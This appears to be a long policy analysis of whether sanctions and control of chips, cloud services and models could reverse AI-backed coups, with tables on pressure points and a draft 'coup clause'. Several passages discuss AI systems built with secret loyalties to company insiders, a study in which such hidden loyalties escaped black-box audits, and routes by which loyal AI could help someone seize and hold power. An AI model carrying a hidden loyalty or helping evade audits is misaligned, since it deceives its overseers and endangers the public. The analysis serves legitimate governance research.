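The gap has visibly narrowed in hacking. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and find and exploit software flaws on its own, according to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access to strengthen their defences. Developers have since built more capable systems.

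The post's main conclusion is that it now takes fewer people to cause targeted disruption at a critical moment, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one. *The coup that arrived early*, another response to Mythos, goes too far in claiming that Forethought's threat models had started to look like a description of the present. Three of the five routes depend on fully autonomous machines doing soldiers' work, and no army has made that change.

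Progress on the other requirements is uneven. Companies already use AI heavily in their own research, though people still direct it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code by 2024, and AI has since taken over much more of the coding at leading developers. Secret loyalties remain difficult to build well, and *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated ones among the harder attacks on AI systems. They may also be difficult to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that small test models with a hidden loyalty mostly escaped outside audits, though checks of the training data revealed the loyalty.

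### The argument that pressure would fail

Forethought does not examine foreign sanctions. The case against them combines its claims about AI with the record of past coups:

1. Coup-makers give way when they expect staying to cost them more than leaving. This is an inference from cases such as Haiti in 1994.
2. Outsiders impose that cost through people the coup-makers need, money they need and force they fear. This too is an inference from the record.
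3. Advanced AI could replace the people, supply the money and strengthen the defence. Forethought argues for each of these abilities, but not for their effect on sanctions.
4. Advanced AI could let a new ruler consolidate power before sanctions have time to hurt. This is an inference from what Forethought expects about the speed of AI.

By the same reasoning, AI could defeat deterrence without making sanctions any less painful. The hypothetical colonel values power at 100 and failure at −60. With a 50 per cent chance of success, he stays in barracks if sanctions are certain to reduce the value of power by 60. If AI raises his chance to 80 per cent, his expected value is 0.8 × (100 − 60) − 0.2 × 60 = +20, and he goes ahead. He would do so at any chance above 60 per cent.

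The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that coup-makers weigh staying against leaving. Some rulers, like Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire, hold out until opposing troops defeat them. Force can still remove a ruler who won't be persuaded, but AI could make persuasion harder. Forethought thinks a ruler with loyal AI systems might stay in power indefinitely, and few offers of exile could be as attractive as that.

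### Can machines replace the people who might refuse?

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that soldiers can abandon a ruler either by overthrowing him or by declining to defend him against an uprising or rebellion. Jammeh's army did something close to refusing to defend him when it would not resist the troops at the border. A machine that obeyed only the ruler would not abandon him in either way.

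Forethought recommends training military AI to reject illegal orders and spreading control among several officers. But *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls weapons that refuse orders a "non-starter" because armies want machines that extend their will. Human supervision may not help much either. Writers in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, expect people overseeing systems that operate at machine speed to keep at best an illusion of control.

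The best objection is that machines still depend on people to repair them, run the power stations and bring in spare parts. A commenter on a blog post by Roff about autonomous weapons and domestic repression suggested that riot-control robots might need a lot of remote supervision. The ruler would then still need some loyal people, though fewer, and digital records would help him watch them.

Relying on a few engineers instead of an army could help or hurt a ruler. Twenty engineers are easier to pay and guard than 10,000 soldiers, but losing five of them might stop his machines, while the army could carry on without 500 soldiers. Foreign governments could also target 20 known people with visa bans or offers of asylum far more precisely than they could target an army. Forethought would answer that robots will eventually do the repairs too. That requires automating mines, factories and transport,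 which is a much larger change than replacing soldiers with robots.

A ruler who controls AI systems does not necessarily control territory. If those systems run the payroll, he can stop an official's salary remotely, but he cannot hold a distant province that way. Sierra Leone's junta held the capital while militias fought it in the countryside. An AI-backed junta would need enough machines, or enough willing people, in such places.

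### Money, force and time

Niger's junta survived the embargo by relying on cash taxes and domestic oil, and by defaulting on its bonds. AI could provide more income than these did. Forethought expects advanced systems to earn trillions of dollars, and warns that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, as happens in some oil states.

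But AI earns money only if somebody buys what it produces. If the customers are abroad, their governments can forbid the payments, which is easier than stopping a tax collector in Niamey from taking cash at a market. An embargo might therefore hurt a small exporter of AI services more than sanctions hurt Niger. A country with a huge home market would be much less vulnerable.

Autonomous weapons would help a usurper mainly by removing doubt about whether anyone will fight for him. Their military value depends on what weapons his opponents have. If neighbours can buy similar machines, AI would make a war more damaging for both sides and give him no lasting advantage. His machines would also need fuel, electricity and parts, so an embargo that would barely affect riflemen could disable them.

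The effect on timing is harder to judge. Mali's junta gave way quickly in 2012, but even it took 15 days to sign an agreement. According to Forethought, an AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. The Council on Foreign Relations already tells American officials that protecting their interests after a coup depends heavily on the first hours.

However, planning rarely slows a coup down. New rulers have to wait for people to decide whether to obey, and faster planning with AI shortens that wait only a little. Where the army is united, the wait is already short, as it was in Niger.

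The order of events strengthens the argument. Colonels usually seize power first and then try to win obedience, but in several of Forethought's scenarios a leader spends months or years lawfully installing loyal AI systems and seizes power only afterwards. By the time anyone could call it a coup, consolidation would be largely complete. Secret loyalties would give foreign governments no warning. Open preparations would give them far more warning than a colonel does, but their coup clauses would not yet apply.

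### A small junta, a leading state and a company

How much these objections matter depends on who seizes power. The judgements below are inferences from the record, except for claims credited to a source.

| Who seizes power | Strongest outside pressure | When it could work | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A junta in a small state that rents foreign AI | Ending the AI service, alongside ordinary sanctions | After the coup as well as before | Similar to today, or better |
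| The head of a state that leads in AI | Joint action by states with comparable AI or essential supplies | Mostly before he automates the army | Poor |
| Company insiders with secretly loyal systems | Detection, arrest and personal sanctions | Before they act | Fair if somebody notices, otherwise very poor |

If a junta in a small state used a foreign company's AI systems to run surveillance, border checks and the payroll, it would need that company's cooperation as well as its supporters' at home. If it had also dismissed the clerks who used to do this work, losing the service could leave it unable to govern. Niger replaced Nigerian electricity with its own diesel plants, but a junta may have no comparable substitute for a withdrawn AI system.

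A junta might, though, keep a copy of a model that anyone can download. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that abilities like those of Mythos will reach competitors and eventually open models. A foreign patron could also supply the service, just as Russia supplied Mali's junta with fighters. The deposed government may not know whom to contact about this. A commenter on that paper expects the states most at risk to have weak institutions, poor control of the army, a few critical digital systems that may be foreign, and no relationship with the leading AI companies. ECOWAS or the African Union would probably have to approach those companies for them.

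**The head of a leading AI state** starts with lawful command of the army. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution, which makes a self-coup with their help very difficult, but that current law might allow military robots that simply obey the president. Legislators and officials could still insist on other rules for the robots, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that leaders may be able to remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

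Very little of what worked in West Africa would work against a power grab in the United States. The United States is an aid donor, so it would lose little from an aid cutoff. Suspension from a regional organisation would hardly matter to it, and broad sanctions on an economy that large would badly hurt the countries imposing them. Nobody could credibly threaten to invade a nuclear power, with or without AI. A self-coup might also leave no rival president for foreign governments to recognise.

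Sanctions that need several years to work could face a target that grows stronger relative to the states imposing them. Under steady exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead of another stays ahead by the same ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio widens even though both countries follow the same path. Suppose output after *t* years is 10/(10 − *t*). A country with a one-year head start has 11 per cent more output than its rival in year 1, twice as much in year 9, and three times as much half a year later. Such growth cannot continue for ever, and shortages of power or hardware might stop it early.

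This is why *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing Forethought's work on the forum LessWrong, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. Someone replied that a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race, but that the argument fails if the race is very tight. The effect of foreign pressure also depends on the size of the lead. Close competitors, and states that control something the leader cannot replace, would keep some influence. Other states would have to hope that Americans, or the citizens of whichever country led, refused to cooperate in time.

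AI company executives who plan to seize power using systems secretly loyal to them have no army, treasury or territory at first, and they live under a government that can arrest them. They are also more exposed to personal sanctions than most colonels who lead coups, because they are likely to hold shares and property through the international financial system. Before they act, ordinary law enforcement could stop them, and foreign governments could help by sharing evidence and freezing assets.

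Pressure can begin only once someone notices the power grab. Stix and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems only internally, where a few people could accumulate power undetected. *AI Integrity* says executives could face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in capabilities. They might also never announce a takeover. *Pathways to collapse* describes a faction that controls systems essential to government and gains discretionary power during a disputed succession or period of unrest, without an open coup. Most coup rules would not cover this. Section 7008 applies only when someone deposes an elected leader, and the African Union's list covers open seizures of power and open refusals to give it up.

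If the insiders took over a leading AI state, outsiders would face much the same problem as if its president had seized power, with two differences. The usurpers would have no lawful claim to office, so foreign governments could continue to recognise the elected leader. But governments that had bought from the same company might find that the systems in their own ministries and armies were secretly loyal to the usurpers, which could weaken the coalition meant to impose sanctions.

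### Jammeh with loyal machines

In this hypothetical, Jammeh had rented AI systems to run his administration in December 2016 and had a few hundred armed machines that obeyed only him, with everything else unchanged. The outcomes in the last column are inferences based on abilities that Forethought describes.

| What led to his departure | With loyal machines |
| --- | --- |
| The electoral commission published a result, and he conceded. | This might never happen. Forethought fears that rulers will replace the staff of electoral commissions with loyal AI. |
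| ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN recognised Adama Barrow. | This still holds if the result came out. Without one they might have no winner to recognise, as in Guinea-Bissau. |
| Ministers and ambassadors resigned. | This weakens. AI could do much of the ministers' work, but foreign capitals would not accept it as an ambassador. |
| The army chief reportedly said his men would not fight. | This breaks if the machines can fight without them. |
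| West African troops gathered at the border. | The troops still come, but the threat is less believable. |
| Mediators offered him a safe exit. | The offer still stands, but he has less reason to take it. |

The army's refusal to fight matters most because it made Senegal's threat to invade believable. In the earlier invented example, Jammeh's removal was worth 10 to Senegal, and its losses from invading would be 4 if his army stood aside and 24 if it fought. If the machines are 95 per cent certain to fight, Senegal's expected loss is 0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 4 = 23. That exceeds the 10 it would gain, so invading is no longer worthwhile, and Jammeh can work this out and would have little reason to believe the threat.

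Suppose, however, that the company renting him the systems abandons him, as the army chief did in reality, and switches them off on 19 January, the day the African Union stops recognising him. If that leaves a 20 per cent chance that the machines still work, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, and Senegal can again credibly threaten to invade.

If Jammeh had held the machines' software himself, his neighbours could still have used The Gambia's geography to cut off fuel and spare parts. A blockade might eventually have disabled the machines, but it would have taken longer than the two days between Barrow's oath and Jammeh's flight, and Gambians would have faced shortages in the meantime.

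## What other states could withhold, or promise in advance, against an AI-backed power grab

A company that rents AI to a small junta could switch the systems off, but the states that lead in AI have their own data centres. Other governments would have to withhold the chips, memory, chipmaking machines and new models that those data centres need. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the chip supply chain as extremely concentrated, with a few factories producing nearly all high-end AI chips.

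### Five inputs and how fast each would bite

Nobody has yet cut off a leading AI state completely, so the times below are estimates based on how each input works.

| Input | Who holds it | How soon a cutoff would hurt | Where controls have leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial maker of the most advanced type; American and Japanese firms make other essential tools. | Years, or sooner if the makers also stop servicing installed machines | China bought many older machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the advanced type. |
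| Chip fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Months for new chips; installed chips keep running | TSMC's chips reached the Chinese company Huawei through another customer. |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Months, or longer with a stockpile | Chinese firms stockpiled it before Washington restricted sales in December 2024. |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Hours or days | Chinese firms rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. |
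| Models and updates | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Minutes for a hosted model; slowly for a copy the user already holds | Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. |

The effect of cutting off a country's chip supply depends heavily on how many chips it already has. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, normally adds 50,000 a year and loses 5 per cent of its stock each year to breakdowns. A year after a complete cutoff it has 95,000 chips instead of 145,000. Its rulers are well behind their plans, but they can still do almost everything they could do on the day of the coup. If the country had instead rented 80,000 of its 100,000 chips from foreign cloud companies, those companies could cut off four fifths of its computing at once. Microsoft showed how quickly a company can withdraw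 services in July 2025, when it suspended those it provided to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under European sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

A chip embargo also does more to stop a state from training new models than from using existing ones. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Running millions of copies to replace a civil service would still take large data centres, so an embargo could limit how much of the state a usurper automates.

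Better methods weaken the embargo further. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A usurper who has a tenth of the chips a model requires today, and who keeps up with new methods, could therefore train it after about two years at the slow rate or about seven months at the fast one.

Smuggling is hard to measure because it leaves few formal records. Grunewald and Fist, whose 2025 study Barnett cites, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. Governments that want the revenue can weaken their own export controls more than smugglers do. Also in December 2025, President Donald Trump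 said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it could then legally sell there.

These leaks may matter less than they did in West Africa, because losing any one essential input stops a chip factory. Suppose four countries each control one such input, and each has a 30 per cent chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. An ordinary blockade by four neighbours would need all of them to close their borders, and at the same odds the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. In practice the four suppliers would fear the same retaliation and would probably give way together, so the real advantage is smaller.

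### A seizure inside the United States or China

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have the most power to restrict American AI, but all four depend on the United States for their defence. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American soldiers, and Taiwan buys most of its arms from the United States. Washington could also retaliate by stopping production of ASML's most advanced machines, which contain American-made light sources. A usurper could threaten to withhold American troops, arms and parts on his first day, while the loss of new chips would not affect him for months.

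China could put pressure on the United States without fearing for its own defence. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and suspended them weeks later in a trade truce in which the United States also made concessions. But China has little reason to want the American constitution restored, and a usurper could use Chinese involvement to portray his opponents as foreign agents.

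If the seizure took place in China, the United States and its allies would have less left to withhold. They already deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines and many of the best chips, so after a coup they could cut off only what it still receives. Cuts to foreign aid weaken the American coup clause in the same way, by leaving less aid to suspend. China also retaliates quickly. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in September 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factories in China. European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. It is also unclear whom outsiders would try to restore in Beijing, since Chinese voters do not choose their leaders and most coup clauses protect elected governments.

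No outside sanction appears to have forced out the rulers of a state this large. Western governments suspended loans and arms sales to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the Communist Party stayed in power. They froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Vladimir Putin was still president four years later. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 to halt its expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked within five months. A state that faces the loss of an essential supply may try to seize the source, so Japan's response is an alarming precedent for proposals to cut off chips from Taiwan.

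The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the closest example of a successful reversal. Western governments froze aid, but the plotters failed within three days mainly because elite troops would not obey an order to storm the Russian parliament, whereas loyal machines might have.

### Threatening sabotage before anyone gets too far ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another with threats made before any of them has an overwhelming lead in AI. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would answer a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They would start with espionage and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would make the bid.

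The main red line would be AI research that runs without human researchers, because a small lead could then grow very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that today's AI projects are vulnerable enough for deterrence to work. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

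MAIM is a plan for rivalry between states, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime. MAIM would help against a coup mainly by keeping the leading state's advantage small enough for foreign pressure to matter. It would not stop a president who automated his own army without trying to get ahead of other countries. Sabotage after a coup would damage the country that outsiders wanted to return to lawful government, and give the usurper a real foreign attack to justify emergency rule.

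Critics doubt that states would carry out the threat even against a rival. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch, so a state could advance gradually without giving its rivals an obvious moment to strike. The target can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, as the United States did in 2018 when it declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that lost a data centre could also rebuild it or train its models elsewhere.

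In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other so nervously that a misreading could start a war. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

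Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this danger comes from the race and would exist without their plan. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter. For example, no state has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. Their point about red lines is fair, but a saboteur would still fear retaliation.

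The nuclear comparison also bears on sanctions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of acting, the prize must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With invented values of 10 for *I*, 100 for *D* and one half for π, it must be worth 120. If π falls to one tenth, it must be worth 1,000. Secure retaliatory forces discourage attack because they lower π. If π is one half but there is no retaliation, the prize need only be worth 20.

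In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser cannot retaliate. Sanctions imposed after a coup are a form of retaliation, so on these assumptions they would not deter anyone who expected to control the winning state.

Whether one state could become that dominant is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people who expect the leader to be able to neutralise every opponent easily with people who expect AI to replace much human work without changing the basic balance of power. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, other states would keep some leverage for years.

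### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they hope would make a preventive war against the United States less likely. One method is to ensure that breaking the promise would harm the United States, for instance by making the promise publicly and staking the country's reputation on it. Another is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack in this way later.

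They describe two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that has since become far more powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained and wait. A government's intentions can also change when the people in it change. Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind of reassurance would fail because Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances about superintelligence. Patell and Guest answer that complete trust may be unnecessary, because adversaries are also unsure whether AI dominance is possible, and a modest increase in confidence could be enough to stop them from starting a war.

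A coup is an extreme case of changed intentions. The usurper did not make the previous government's promises, and having just broken his own country's constitution, he is unlikely to worry about the country's reputation. Only guarantees he cannot undo would still protect other countries. Patell and Guest consider hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. Such hardware might survive a change of rulers if no single office could remove it.

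Mazarr would combine restraint with hiding, dispersing and defending the AI industry so that no foreign attack could disable it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is sensible protection against a foreign enemy, but whoever seized the state would inherit it, and other states would find the hardened data centres as difficult to disable after a coup as before.

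### Keeping the ability to say no

Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Chips could spread too widely to track, and developers could learn to train dangerous models on small or scattered clusters. Someone could build or release a model that nobody can recall. Governments could also lack the political will to act. Several of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and the last chance may pass without warning, so Barnett wants governments to act early.

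He recommends tracking chips, building tamper-resistant location checks into new ones, and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would get cloud access instead. These measures are meant to make a limit on training enforceable, but they would also preserve leverage over a junta in a small state that rents its computing.

Barnett's plan depends on preventing AI chips from spreading, which could make a coup in a leading state more dangerous. If most of the world's AI chips sit in a few large American data centres, a usurper in Washington gains those chips and the power to cut off everyone who rents them. Smaller countries could protect themselves by keeping some chips at home, but that would conflict with the plan. The major powers may also reject his proposed inspections. He cites the nuclear treaties under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust,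 but those took years to negotiate, and a coup would not allow that much time.

### What a coup clause would need

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes close to proposing an AI coup clause. It urges the United States to commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a foreign state steals an AI model or attacks AI infrastructure. That would help protect American AI from foreign states, but it would not protect people from whoever controls the AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* addresses coups, but all its proposals are domestic. No government or international organisation appears to have adopted a coup clause for AI-backed seizures of power.

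Such a clause could look like this:

| Part | Draft rule | Past failure it responds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Someone takes or keeps power illegally and prevents the legislature, the courts or the voters from removing him. Nobody has to prove that he used AI. | Section 7008 did not cover Tunisia in 2021, because the president who suspended parliament was already in office. |
| Early alert | One person gains sole command of armed AI or of the systems that run the treasury or elections, or auditors find a secret loyalty. The only consequence is a demand for inspection. | Coup clauses usually apply only after the seizure, when consolidation may already be under way. |
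| Deciding body | A standing council of states that supply the main inputs decides by majority. No member has a veto, and the accused state has no vote. | Washington never decided whether Egypt's army had carried out a coup in 2013. |
| Deadline | Members pause new shipments, licences and updates within 72 hours, without declaring that the government has fallen. They vote on a full cutoff within 30 days. | Washington took 76 days over Niger, where the army command backed the coup on the second day. |
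| Waiver | The council may exempt hospitals, water, power and safety repairs for 90 days at a time and must publish each exemption. The army, the police and surveillance agencies get none. | ECOWAS listed no exemption for food or medicine in Niger, while importers abused a loose exemption in Haiti. |
| Lifting | The people who seized power have left office and did not stand in the election. Inspectors confirm that nobody has sole command of the systems. Sanctions end in stages and return if the terms are broken. | The UN suspended its embargo on Haiti before the army commander had resigned, and Gabon's coup leader ended American restrictions by winning an election. |

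The trigger leaves out AI because outsiders could rarely prove its role in time, and a president who cancels an election has done the same wrong whether he relies on AI or soldiers. The early alert must concern AI, since Forethought expects some leaders to lawfully install AI systems loyal to them before they seize power. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how officials use their systems, and that much of this work is secret, so the companies may notice very little. Refusal to admit inspectors would often be the only sign, but governments with ordinary military secrets would refuse too.

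Before sanctions are lifted, inspectors could check who commands the army's machines and the large data centres, but they could not show that a deposed ruler had kept no copy of the AI model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because developers make many copies of a model during training and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

False alarms would be common. Suppose the council reviews 200 suspicious episodes a year, of which two are real preparations for a coup. If it recognises 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will raise about 12 alarms, and only about two will be right. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each led to a request for inspection, but not if each shut down a country's computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example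 of such a mistake between rivals, in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence.

Members could also abuse the clause. A supplier might accuse a commercial rival to cripple its AI industry, or a government might call an ally's election defeat a coup. Requiring a majority makes this harder unless the members share interests. The states that control the inputs are mostly rich allies of the United States, and other countries would expect them to treat an American president more leniently than an African general.

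The clause would also give every buyer a reason to find suppliers that don't use it. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso left ECOWAS after its embargoes, and governments that feared being cut off by a foreign supplier could turn to Chinese services or to models they can download. Suppliers could reduce this fear by making the clause optional. An elected government could sign a contract that stops service to its army and treasury if someone overthrows it, much as ECOWAS members agreed in advance to collective action against coups. The government would accept a risk of wrongful cutoff to make its own overthrow less attractive, but a president planning a self-coup would refuse to sign.
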